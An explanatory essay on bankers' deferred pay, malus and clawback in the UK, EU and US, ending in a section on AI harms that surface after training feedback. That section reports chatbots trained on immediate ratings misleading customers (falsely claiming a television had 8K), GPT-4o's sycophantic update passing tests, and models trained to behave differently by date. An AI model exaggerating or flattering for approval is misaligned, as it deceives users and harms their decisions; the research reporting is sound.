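In November 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority's *CP16/24* proposed reducing the minimum deferral period to five years for senior managers and four for other material risk-takers. The final rules of October 2025 set four years for both groups and let senior managers receive the first part of their deferred pay after one year instead of three.

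The regulators' press release, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), described the change as a cut from eight years to four. The eighth year was a period of up to 12 months when senior managers could not sell shares that had already vested. They could still lose money if the share price fell, but the bank could no longer use malus to cancel the award. The period in which it could do so therefore fell from seven years to four.

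Competition with other countries was one of the main reasons for the shorter deferral period. Banks had told the regulators that seven years made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other industries such as technology. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had called the UK an "international outlier" on deferral, according to Slaughter and May's *More risk, more reward*. The regulators were also concerned that banks had responded to long deferral by paying more in salary, which a bank can't cancel when a loss appears. They wanted a simpler rule, and believed four years was long enough to catch most problems.

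Their evidence was that 70% of adverse outcomes surfaced within four years of the decision. They rejected a three-year period, which one respondent wanted, because fewer than half surfaced that soon. So more than a fifth of all cases surfaced in the fourth year alone. If harms surfaced at a constant rate, as in the earlier model, 70% within four years would imply about 60% within three, so the real cases surfaced later than the model predicts. If nearly as many cases surfaced in each of the fifth, sixth and seventh years as in the fourth, the old deferral period would have covered most of the other 30%.

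The 70% figure comes from pay reports that large banks submitted between 2018 and 2022. The regulators had to make assumptions to match different parts of the data, and they called the findings "indicative rather than definitive". The figure counts cases and ignores their size, so a scandal as large as payment protection insurance could count the same as a minor breach. It also excludes harm that nobody had yet discovered. On the other hand, the regulators measured from the decision, while deferral runs from the award at the end of the working year, so banks have up to a year more than the comparison suggests.

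The amount that malus can cancel also shrinks during the four years, because the bank pays part of the money each year. Under the old rules, a bank deferred £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus and paid £120,000 in each of Years 3 to 7. The new minimum deferral is £468,000, which the bank can pay in four annual parts of £117,000 from Year 1. If a problem surfaces just before the Year 3 payment, malus can cancel £234,000 on the new schedule, compared with £600,000 on the old one. By the end of Year 4, the bank can have paid the whole bonus, when £360,000 would still have been unpaid under the old rules.

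One way to compare the rules is to multiply each payment by the number of years for which the bank can still cancel it. For this bonus, the old seven-year rule gives 3 million pound-years and the new rule gives 1.17 million. The three-year minimum of 2011 gives 1.2 million, because it required the bank to defer the full £600,000. By this measure, the new rule puts slightly less at stake than the 2011 rule, which the parliamentary commission thought too weak.

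The regulators hope that shorter deferral will encourage banks to replace salary with bonuses, which would put more money at risk. Banks are free to do this because the regulators removed a cap on bonuses in 2023. But to restore the old 3 million pound-years, the manager's bonus would have to rise from £1 million to about £2.2 million, and a bonus that large might tempt the manager to take more risk.

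The Prudential Regulation Authority also relied on banks' powers to freeze awards and to cut pay from other years. A freeze works only if someone suspects a problem before the money vests. Neither power helps much if the harm surfaces in Year 6, after the person responsible has left. Clawback may still apply then if the bank can show misconduct, error or a failure of risk management.

Regulators had had little time to see how seven-year deferral worked when they proposed shortening it in November 2024. It first applied to bonuses for 2016, which banks normally awarded early in 2017 and finished paying in 2024, so only one year's awards had gone through the full period.

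Banks could apply the shorter period to older awards that had not yet vested. A senior manager with an award from early 2020 might have been expecting payments in 2026 and 2027, which the bank could now release at once. If a decision made in 2019 causes harm after an early release, the manager escapes malus, but the shorter period can't have influenced that decision, because nobody in 2019 could have planned around it.

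Most of the 20 responses to the consultation strongly supported the changes. Andrew Speke, spokesperson for the High Pay Centre, a think tank, called them a "slippery slope" in Board Agenda's *Rule change means earlier bonuses for bankers* (2025), though he accepted that they did not restore pre-2008 conditions. He thought they would mainly benefit a small number of highly paid bankers and do little for the wider economy. His objection is mostly about fairness and who gains. The regulators' own figures support a more specific worry, that roughly three in ten known problems surface after the new deferral period, when banks have weaker powers to respond.

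The case for the cut is stronger if bankers discount pay at 30% a year. The last years of a seven-year deferral would then add little deterrence and cost banks a lot. But those years would still let a bank recover money and avoid rewarding harm, even if the threat of losing pay hadn't changed anyone's behaviour.

### Clawback after the cut

For the highest-paid staff, clawback still lasts seven years, or ten for senior managers under investigation. The regulators kept these periods partly to cover harms that surface after the shorter deferral period ends. For three years after the last deferred payment, a bank therefore has only clawback, which applies in fewer circumstances than the power to withhold deferred pay. A senior manager whose reasonable-looking strategy fails in Year 6 would have risked losing deferred pay under the old rules but now keeps all of it.

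The regulators also reduced the number of people subject to seven-year clawback. Under the earlier rules, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Structures*, it applied to any material risk-taker at a larger firm who earned more than £500,000 or received more than 33% of their earnings as a bonus. The authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025) raised the earnings threshold to £660,000. If someone earned £600,000, including a £190,000 bonus, the bank previously had to defer part of the bonus and keep all of it open to clawback for seven years. Now the bank can pay the whole bonus immediately and has to keep it open to clawback for only one year. If the bank chooses to defer part of the bonus, that part must stay open to clawback for five years.

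The regulators estimated that the new threshold would raise the share of material risk-takers exempt from deferral and some other rules from 21% to 29%. They reasoned that a bonus gives someone little reason to take risks if it is a small part of their pay. That may be true of many people, but £190,000 is still a lot of money to lose.

One change went in the opposite direction and now requires banks to consider cutting the pay of managers whose role made them responsible for a problem, because banks had seldom done so. This may help with slow harm, since a manager may still be there and earning bonuses when the harm surfaces, even if the junior employee who caused it has left. The change has no effect if the manager has left too.

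### Europe and the United States

The European Union set the three-to-five-year minimum that Britain used after the crisis. It later raised the general minimum to four years, with five for the top managers of significant banks, and Britain adopted both figures before it stopped following EU rules. Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers bonuses the final rules* still describes European deferral as typically three to five years. Britain's new minimum matches the EU's for most staff but is a year shorter for the chief executive of a large bank. EU law also requires banks to have malus or clawback arrangements but sets no minimum period for clawback.

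After Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government recommended tighter rules on bank pay, including clawback, in April 2024.

American clawback law deals mainly with false accounts. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies when misconduct forces a listed company to *restate*, or formally correct, its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus or share-based pay they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after it first published the false figures. They owe this money even if they took no part in the misconduct, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can enforce the repayment.

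The 12 months determine which pay the executives must return, whereas the British seven years determine how long a bank has to act. If a fraud comes to light after three years, the executives can still lose their pay from those 12 months. They keep any later pay they earned because the fraud had made the company look successful, unless later accounts were false too.

The SEC adopted a broader rule, Rule 10D-1, in October 2022, and listed companies had to have clawback policies that complied with it by December 2023. The rule applies to all executive officers and doesn't require misconduct. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover the part of executives' bonuses that it would not have paid under the correct figures. The rule covers bonuses from the three completed financial years before the company needed to restate. Suppose an error inflates profits from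 Year 1 to Year 5 and the company discovers it in Year 6. Executives must return the excess from Years 3, 4 and 5 but can keep it from Years 1 and 2, and they would keep more if the company discovered the error later.

Neither rule covers bad decisions that the company recorded properly. If a bank loses money because interest rates rise after it buys long-term bonds, or because loans it valued honestly later default, it has not published false accounts. Its executives can keep their bonuses even if the loss appears within a year.

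Section 956 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act could have filled this gap. It required six federal agencies to write joint rules against bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. Their 2016 proposal would have made the largest institutions defer much of senior executives' bonuses for up to four years and keep them open to clawback for seven years after vesting. Some payments would have remained at risk for 11 years, much longer than in Britain, though the clawback was for misconduct and similar faults. The agencies did not finalise the proposal. Several put it forward again in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and the law requires the agencies to act together.

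The table lists the main rules and an example of harm that each one misses. "Year 1" means the first year after the award.

| Rule | Length | Starting point | Trigger | People covered | Harm that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deferral and malus, from October 2025 | At least 4 years | Award | Misbehaviour, serious error, failure of risk management or a downturn | Higher-paid material risk-takers | A product that fails in Year 6 |
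| UK clawback, higher-paid staff | 7 years, or up to 10 for senior managers under investigation | Award | The same, except a downturn | Higher-paid material risk-takers | A loss in Year 6 from a decision that seemed reasonable |
| UK clawback, other staff | 5 years for deferred pay, 1 year for the rest | Award | Conduct that caused significant losses, or unfitness for the job | Material risk-takers below the pay threshold | Mis-selling found in Year 3, if the bank paid the bonus at once |
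| EU deferral | At least 4 years, or 5 for top managers of significant banks | Award | Poor performance, or conduct that caused significant losses | Material risk-takers | A product that fails in Year 7 |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Pay from 12 months | First publication of the false accounts | Restatement caused by misconduct | Chief executive and chief financial officer | A fraud by a trader, who keeps the bonus |
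| US Rule 10D-1 | Pay from 3 financial years | Counted back from the need to restate | Restatement for a material error, with or without fault | Executive officers of listed companies | A properly recorded loan that defaults |

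## How firms and staff responded to deferral and clawback

Regulators set the minimum length of deferral and clawback, but banks decide how much to pay, what an employee must achieve to earn a bonus and whether to take any of it back. Employees can contest a clawback or move to another firm. There is some evidence of all these responses, but most of it concerns changes in pay and accounts, and very little covers the resulting harm for more than a few years.

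### Pay after the 2016 deferral rules

The longer deferral periods that Britain introduced in 2016 applied to only some of the material risk-takers at each bank, so researchers could compare them with colleagues whose deferral period stayed at three years. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) made this comparison in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, using confidential pay records that six large UK banks had sent to the regulator for 2014 to 2019. The records don't include names, so the researchers tracked individuals by details such as job title, department and location, which worked for about 60% of the entries.

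Their study of deferral covers five of the banks from 2014 to 2017. Among the 778 people who appear in all four years, total pay rose between 2015 and 2016 by an average of 8.9% for the 298 whose deferral period got longer, and by 6.8% for the other 480. In a larger sample, after allowing for lasting differences between individuals, the longer period was associated with an extra rise of about 3.2%, or £30,000 a year for someone on the affected group's average pay of £943,000.

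Hoffmann and colleagues' theory implies that banks would have to pay staff something for waiting, but the extra 3.7% that went to people who moved to five-year deferral looks like a lot. At a discount rate of 4% a year, moving from three equal yearly payments to five makes the deferred money worth about 3.5% less. Banks deferred roughly half of each bonus, and the bonus was roughly half of total pay, so a rise of about 0.9% in total pay would have made up for the delay. Sakalauskaite and Harris suggest that the rest may be compensation for the greater risk of losing the money, through malus or a fall in the share price. Bankers may also be very impatient. Regulators had cited a discount rate of 30% a year in 2014, and at that rate the delay alone would justify a rise of about 3.1%.

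The longer deferral period may not have caused the rise. The affected staff were more senior, and some may have been promoted that year. Britain also began holding top bank managers personally accountable for their areas in 2016, and banks may have paid them more for that. Those rules can't fully explain the rise, because the staff who moved to five-year deferral were not subject to them. But in a narrower comparison, among staff with three-year deferral in 2014, pay rose only about 1.2% more for those who moved to five years than for those who stayed on three, a difference that could easily be chance.

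Banks also cut back on voluntary deferral. In 2015 they deferred more of senior managers' bonuses than the rules required. For the group that moved to seven years, this extra amount fell from 12.8% of the bonus in 2015 to 6.9% in 2016. The reduction offset little of the new rule's effect. Before the change, banks deferred 70% of these managers' bonuses, and the average wait was two years if they paid that out equally over three years. Afterwards they deferred 64%, and the average wait was at least five years. For a £100,000 bonus, the deferred amount multiplied by the average wait rose from 140,000 pound-years to at least 320,000.

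The banks also did not respond by shifting staff with longer deferral from bonuses to salary. Bonuses fell relative to fixed pay in 2016 for everyone, and no faster for these staff. The comparison ends in 2017, so it would miss a slower shift.

### Pay under the bonus cap

The *bonus cap* was a separate rule, in force in Britain from 2014 until 2023. It limited a bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Most of the largest UK banks used the higher limit, and only about 4% of the people in the study came close to it.

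The cap changed the form of pay for the few people whose bonuses were close to it. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared people whose bonuses had reached 175% to 200% of fixed pay with colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%. In the following year, the first group's fixed pay grew about five percentage points more, and their total pay grew at least as fast. Most of the increase came through role-based allowances, which are payments attached to a particular job that count as fixed pay.

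Banks can't apply malus or clawback to allowances, so the cap moved roughly £22,000 a year out of reach of both for each person near the limit. Regulators shortened deferral in 2025 partly because they worried that long deferral had encouraged banks to pay more in salary. Some of that growth in fixed pay may have come from the cap instead.

### Malus in two laboratory experiments

Pay records can't show whether anyone took less risk. Economists at the Bank of England and a colleague at the London School of Economics tested this directly in a laboratory, in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018). The participants were 392 master's students from the School, according to *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* (2019), an article by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates.

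Each student first chose one of six assets in which to invest an imaginary inheritance. The choice earned them nothing and served to measure how much risk they would take with their own money. They then chose again on behalf of an imaginary bank, this time for a real cash bonus. Harris and colleagues had assigned them at random to one of three schemes:

- The *proportional* group earned a share of any profit and lost nothing if the asset made a loss.
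- The *bonus cap* group earned the same share up to a maximum.
- The *malus* group earned the same share, but only if the asset also avoided a loss in the next period.

Under the proportional scheme, more students chose high-risk assets than had done so with the inheritance. Students in the malus and bonus cap groups were less likely to choose them. Malus also did not clearly reduce effort, which Harris and colleagues measured by counting how many tedious sums students attempted in a separate task to uncover more assets. Students attempted an average of 10.3 sums in the malus group and 11.5 in the proportional group, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus cap group averaged 8.8, and 19% of that group attempted none, compared with 7% of the malus group.

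The benefit largely disappeared when students had to hit a high profit target before earning any bonus. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

A simple example shows why a target can have this effect. Suppose a bonus is 1% of profit. In each period, a safe asset has a 95% chance of earning £2 million, and a risky one has a 50% chance of earning £5 million. Otherwise they make a loss. The average bonus from each is then:

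| Bonus scheme | Safe asset | Risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £19,000 | £25,000 |
| Malus | £18,050 | £12,500 |
| Malus with a £4 million target | £0 | £12,500 |

Malus makes the safe asset the better choice by halving the value of the risky asset, which now has to succeed twice. But the safe asset can never reach the £4 million target, so when the target applies, the risky asset is still the better choice because it offers some chance of a bonus.

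Competition with colleagues works in a similar way. If an employee earns a bonus only by beating a colleague who holds the safe asset, the employee can at best tie by holding it too. In a second experiment, published in 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested this with 253 participants, whom a Reuters report by Jones describes as university students. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on how their investments performed relative to their peers'. Malus and the bonus cap reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended only on individual results, but had much less effect when they depended on relative performance. Participants took less risk when their bonus required their whole team to avoid a loss.

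Banks often use both kinds of target, so a bank could obey every deferral rule and still encourage its traders to take risks. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators examine the whole pay package as well as compliance with each rule. They also warn against drawing direct conclusions about real bonus rules from investment games with small sums at stake.

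Neither experiment tested a delay of several years, which is a more basic limit on what they can show about slow-surfacing harm. In the first experiment, malus delayed the bonus by only one period of a game, and later losses could not affect it. None of the students had to choose between an asset that would fail while the bonus could still be cut and one that would fail afterwards. An experiment could quite easily offer that choice, and it would test much more closely whether people deliberately time harm.

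In a third experiment, reported in *Deferred pay*, Sheedy, Zhang and Liao (2023) tested the effects of longer deferral, on the premise that firms can't monitor everything their employees do. Students and finance professionals competed in a tournament in which part of their pay was deferred and depended on ethical conduct. According to *Study* (2022), a Radical Compliance article on the research, longer deferral significantly reduced misconduct. When combined with extra pay for accepting the delay, it also raised productivity, because the offer attracted better workers.

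This gives a more favourable reading of the pay rises in Britain, because some of the extra money may have helped banks attract and keep people who were willing to have their work judged later. Such selection would reduce misconduct even if no individual behaved differently. But a tournament can't show whether that would still hold when the wait lasts most of a career.

### Bank risk after the first pay rules

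Some evidence from real banks also suggests that pay rules helped. Sakalauskaite and Harris cite a 2021 study in which Kleymenova and Tuna examined Britain's first rules on bankers' pay by comparing UK banks with banks abroad and with companies outside finance. After the rules took effect, the UK banks were less exposed to risks to the whole financial system and contributed less to them. Sakalauskaite and Harris also cite a study by Cerasi and colleagues that compared countries that had adopted the international standards on pay with countries that had not. In those that had, bank chief executives' pay became more closely linked to the risks their banks were taking.

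Kleymenova and Tuna's result is the more useful of the two because it covers what happened to banks as well as to pay contracts. But the rules introduced deferral, malus and payment in shares together, and regulators were changing many other bank rules in those years, so the result can't show how much deferral contributed. Since most banks chose a three-year deferral period, it is evidence that some deferral is better than none, but not that seven years is better than three.

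A more sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), introduces a study of Britain's decision to loosen its pay rules. It states that no empirical evidence shows that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. That is a demanding standard, since a rule could reduce risk somewhat without being either.

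### Research cuts instead of accounting adjustments

American clawback policies mostly apply when a company has to correct its accounts, so they give executives a reason not to inflate profits by adjusting accounting estimates, known as *accruals*. Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods on credit and records a $300,000 cost because it expects 3% of that money to go unpaid. An executive can add $200,000 to this year's profit by lowering the estimate to 1%, without any change in the business. If the estimate proves indefensible, the company may have to restate its accounts and recover bonuses.

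The executive could instead cut $200,000 from the research budget. Profit rises by the same amount, but the accounts are accurate, so the company has nothing to restate. The harm comes later, when the company lacks the products the research would have led to.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether clawback policies led companies to switch from one of these kinds of earnings management to the other. Among the large American companies they studied, the number with a clawback policy rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009, well before the law required one. They matched 236 of the adopters with similar companies that had no such policy, then compared how each group changed.

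Companies that adopted clawback relied less on accruals to raise their profits and more on cutting spending, such as on research, sales and administration. Chan and colleagues found that the combined use of the two methods did not fall and may have risen slightly. The switch happened mainly at fast-growing companies and at those whose investors traded in and out quickly, where executives are under the most pressure to meet short-term profit targets.

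Adopters that increased real cuts had higher profits and share returns than other adopters for a while, but the advantage had gone after three years. This resembles what Edmans and colleagues found after buybacks and acquisitions, except that here performance only returned to its earlier level. The study therefore shows a temporary gain more clearly than lasting damage.

It also shows that executives can escape clawback regardless of timing. Restatement-based clawback doesn't cover cuts to research, so an executive who makes them is safe from it however soon the damage appears. The harm is slow because of the kind of action the rule leaves out, and the executive need not have considered when it would surface. A longer clawback period would not close this gap.

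The companies had chosen to adopt clawback, which weakens the comparison. A board worried about its accounts might have introduced the policy while the business was also under pressure to cut costs, and matching companies on size or growth wouldn't remove that difference. Chan and colleagues also left out banks and other financial firms, so the study provides little evidence about bankers.

### Resistance to restatements

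Earlier studies cited by Chan and colleagues were more encouraging. They found that companies with clawback policies misstated their accounts less often, that investors trusted their reported profits more, and that auditors charged them less. These results could mean that the accounts had become more accurate, but a company that restates less often may instead be admitting fewer of its errors, and auditors who charge less may be checking less.

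A clawback that depends on a restatement gives executives a reason not to admit errors. Suppose a finance director has received $1 million in bonuses over three years, $300,000 of it because of an accounting error. The director must repay the $300,000 if the company restates its accounts, but can keep it by persuading the auditor that the error is too small to matter or that the accounting was acceptable. The director may also know more about the disputed figures than anyone else, which makes the auditor easier to persuade.

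Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, studied this conflict in an experiment with finance executives. In an earlier version, described in *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization*, 60 executives faced a restatement that outside auditors had already proposed and that would lead to a clawback. Pyzoha varied how the executives were paid and whether the auditor specialised in the company's industry.

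According to the trade publication CFO, the 112 participants in the published experiment were all chief financial officers, controllers or treasurers at listed companies. Pyzoha concluded that executives may be fighting restatements to protect their pay, and found that they pushed back harder when the auditor was less skilled. He also thought clawback probably makes them more careful when they first prepare the accounts. The fall in restatements may therefore be partly a real improvement and partly concealment, and a count of restatements can't separate the two.

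An experiment with an imaginary company can't show how often this happens in practice. Its advantage over the company studies is that the participants do this job and Pyzoha assigned their circumstances at random, so a cautious company can't have ended up in one group because of its caution.

The studies by Chan and colleagues and by Pyzoha predate Rule 10D-1, which made clawback compulsory for listed American companies and could make executives either more or less inclined to resist restatements. Executives have more reason to resist because boards now have much less freedom to let them keep their bonuses. But the rule also covers some smaller corrections that don't require a company to reissue its old accounts, so describing an error as minor is less likely to save the bonus.

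Delay could still help an executive, because older bonuses fall outside the rule's three-year period. The three years are counted back from the date when the company should have realised that it had to restate, so openly stalling after that date gains nothing, but hiding the problem from the board and the auditor might help.

### Changing employer

A banker can also escape malus by changing jobs. The banker in the earlier example, with a £500,000 bonus, has received £300,000 by the end of Year 1 and is waiting for the other £200,000. A bank usually cancels unvested bonuses when someone leaves for a competitor, so the competitor offers the banker a new £200,000 award to replace the old one. This is called a *buy-out*.

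If the first bank discovers misconduct in Year 2, it has no unpaid award left to cancel and can only claw back the £300,000 it has already paid. The second bank owes the banker £200,000, but its contract may not allow malus for misconduct at another firm. UK rules already prevented the new award from vesting faster than the old one, so the banker still has to wait for the money, but with less risk of losing it over misconduct at the first bank.

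When a banker changes jobs, the new employer may buy out the deferred pay they forfeit by leaving. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in 2013 that this practice was widespread. Buy-outs give bankers who know that a harmful decision is about to come to light a reason to leave early. Most bankers who change jobs surely do so for other reasons, but a buy-out protects them too.

The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority considered four responses to buy-outs in 2014. The simplest was to ban them, but British banks would then struggle to compete for staff with overseas firms and others that could still offer them, and might raise salaries instead. The second was to make the old bank keep the award in place after the banker left. Malus would then work as before, but deferred pay would no longer discourage people from leaving, and the banker would own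 shares in a competitor. The third was to let malus apply to the new award, although the regulators feared having to decide individual cases themselves. The fourth was to leave buy-outs alone and rely on clawback.

The Prudential Regulation Authority eventually chose to let malus and clawback still apply after a banker changed employers. Under rules for awards from 2017, a bank that bought out a new hire's bonus had to write into the contract that it could cut or reclaim the award if the previous employer found misconduct or a failure of risk management. Because the previous employer would make the finding and the new one would apply it, the regulator stayed out of most cases.

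The buy-out rule closes the gap only if the old bank chooses to investigate. The bank would spend time and money examining someone who has already left, and any money recovered from the buy-out would go to a competitor. The rule also can't bind hedge funds or foreign employers outside the regulator's reach, which are the firms Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind when they described managers with good alternatives.

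### Powers that firms seldom use

The right to take back pay has little effect if nobody uses it. In the earlier example of a banker with £300,000 at stake, a seven-year window produced an expected loss of £175,000 from the slow harm, assuming the bank acted every time it discovered the harm. If it acted only one time in five, the expected loss would be £35,000, the same as with a one-year window that the bank always enforced.

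Recoveries are often tiny compared with the harm, as at Lloyds. British banks had seldom cut the pay of responsible managers before the 2025 rules. In the United States, Chan and colleagues wrote that the SEC rarely enforced section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, probably because it had limited resources and found misconduct hard to prove. According to Guerdon Associates, most of Australia's 100 largest listed companies had malus in their executive pay plans by 2019, but its application was limited in most cases.

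Banks find it much easier to withhold pay than to recover it. Of the $136 million that Wells Fargo's board took from John Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, only about $28 million was pay they had already received. The rest was unvested shares and unexercised options. When a bank applies malus, it doesn't pay, and an employee who objects has to sue. Clawback requires the bank to bring the case and show that the contract allows recovery and that the employee's conduct meets one of the permitted grounds, perhaps six years after the event, when witnesses have left and memories have faded.

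Even a bank with a strong case may decide it isn't worth pursuing. The employee may have spent the money, and will have paid tax on it. A British banker on the top rate keeps only about £53,000 of a £100,000 bonus, so the two sides may argue over whether the banker should repay the full amount or only the after-tax sum. Where the bonus depended on the share price, someone has to estimate what the price would have been without the misconduct. Legal fees can easily exceed the likely recovery, especially if the employee makes clear from the start that they will fight. A firm may also worry that a public dispute will put off the people it wants to hire.

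Directors may have their own reasons to avoid going to court to recover a bonus. They approved the bonus, and may also have approved the strategy behind it. To recover pay for mis-selling, a bank might have to prove in court that it mis-sold products, and its customers could then use the same evidence to claim compensation from it.

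## AI harms that appear after training feedback and pre-release tests

People usually rate a chatbot's answer within minutes of reading it, so advice that goes wrong a month later carries no penalty in training.

### How early ratings shape a model

Suppose a chatbot can answer encouragingly or cautiously when people ask whether to leave a steady job and start a business. Right after reading, people score the encouraging answer one point higher, so 73% prefer it under the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. A year later, 60% of them would regret having followed it and would lower its score by three points. If developers collected the ratings then, only 36% would prefer the encouraging answer.

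Training can turn a modest preference into a strong habit. The usual method rewards high scores but also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the simplest case, training ends with

new odds = old odds × e^(d/k)

where the odds are those of an encouraging answer against a cautious one, d is the difference between their scores, and k is the strength of the pull towards the original behaviour. Take a model that starts by encouraging 10% of people, with k at 0.2. After training on the early ratings, it would encourage 94% of them. After training on the later ratings, where d is about −0.56, it would encourage fewer than 1%.

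This pattern results from selection during training. The chatbot doesn't need to know that anyone will stop checking, or even that its advice has consequences, whereas a banker knows the vesting date and values the money. Researchers have trained test models to behave differently depending on the date, so a model can in principle time its behavior deliberately, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such timing.

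The difference also affects the remedy. A banker who hears that the clawback period has doubled may become more careful the same day, but training continues to select for early ratings until developers collect later ratings and train on them.

AI companies have reasons not to train on outcomes that appear late. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a *credit-assignment problem*, in which an outcome arrives so long after a conversation that it is hard to tell which answers contributed to it. If someone's business fails after a year of daily chats, hundreds of answers could have contributed, as could the economy and the person's own decisions. Late feedback is also scarce, and training tends to follow more plentiful signals. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer early approval, because charging by use and aiming to retain customers both reward pleasant conversations,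 even when a user would be better off having fewer of them.

### A shopping adviser rated before and after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested whether the timing of feedback matters by training copies of the same chatbot on different ratings. The chatbot worked for an imaginary online shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer chose among three options and had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot could see every option's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

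The study measured how well each customer did with a score called *utility*. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the essential feature scored −1. Anyone else scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. In one test, televisions A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B cost $1,010, and its resolution was not specified. The possible scores were:

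| Customer's choice | Utility |
|---|---|
| Television C | 1 |
| Television A | 0.77 |
| No purchase | 0 |
| Television B, if it lacks 8K | −1 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

During training, a larger language model played the customers. It compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with the better service. The chatbots trained on 10,000 of these comparisons for each shopping, restaurant or course-advice task. Before giving hindsight feedback, the simulated customer was told whether the product met the requirement.

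One chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction of 0.97 but a utility of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of its customers would have been better off buying nothing. The version trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction of 0.41 but a higher utility of 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

Hindsight helps because an early rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating. The simulation can be imperfect as long as the conversation can't influence its mistakes. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own model instead of the larger one, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

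The effects also spread beyond shopping. On a separate test of whether a model can recognise invented facts in answers to questions, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping advice, but was 58% after training with hindsight. A developer who checked only the shopping advice would have missed the drop.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 U.S. participants recruited online. Each person did one shopping task, and half the group used each chatbot. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The regret rate was based on whether buyers then chose to keep or return the product.

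| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings are so close that the difference could easily be chance, so a company comparing them on first impressions would have had no reason to pick the one that gave better advice. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher first ratings also tended to get higher utility, but there was no significant link among users of the other chatbot. Training had raised that chatbot's first ratings, which seems to have made them useless as a sign of good advice.

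Selection explains the difference between the two chatbots and plain delay can't, because only the information behind the feedback changed.

### How far hindsight reaches

The study's chatbots were small and are now old: Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters respectively. A stronger model might give honest advice more reliably from the start, or it might make bad advice sound more convincing. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

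The delay was also very short. Participants typically finished in under five minutes, and they chose among questions with answers that the chatbots had written in advance. They were harmed by a fact they didn't yet know, not by damage that took time to develop. The study is therefore better evidence about hidden harm than about slow harm, though both have the same effect on a rating given too soon.

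Simulating the outcome was easy too, because the answer was already in the shop's product list. For advice about leaving a job, a simulator would have to predict a year of someone's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with many stages would need simulations that adapt to the circumstances. They compared their simulated customers with real ones in ten shopping scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as most of the people every time, and its choices of what to buy matched theirs 95% of the time. These results are reassuring about the simulated customers but provide little evidence about simulating outcomes further ahead.

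Hindsight feedback can also miss harm when customers learn only about the product they bought, as they did under the main training method. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A had for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A had them, so the customer bought A and overpaid by $180. The customer would have found adjustable racks, as promised, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which customers learned about every option, which brought ratings and utility closer together, but people who take advice in real life seldom find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

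Even when ratings are made with hindsight, training does not penalize the model for harm that appears after the hindsight period ends. Liang and colleagues prove that a long enough period can bring ratings arbitrarily close to those of an evaluator who sees the whole future. The remaining error depends on how much people value the future. If each month counts for a fraction g of the month before, then N months of hindsight leave out up to g^(N+1) of everything that could matter. For someone who values each month 10% less than the last, a year of hindsight leaves out up to 25% and two years up to 7%. For someone who values each month only 1% less, a year leaves out up to 88%.

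### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used remembered details about people, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

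The update then went through several kinds of test:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the new model in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

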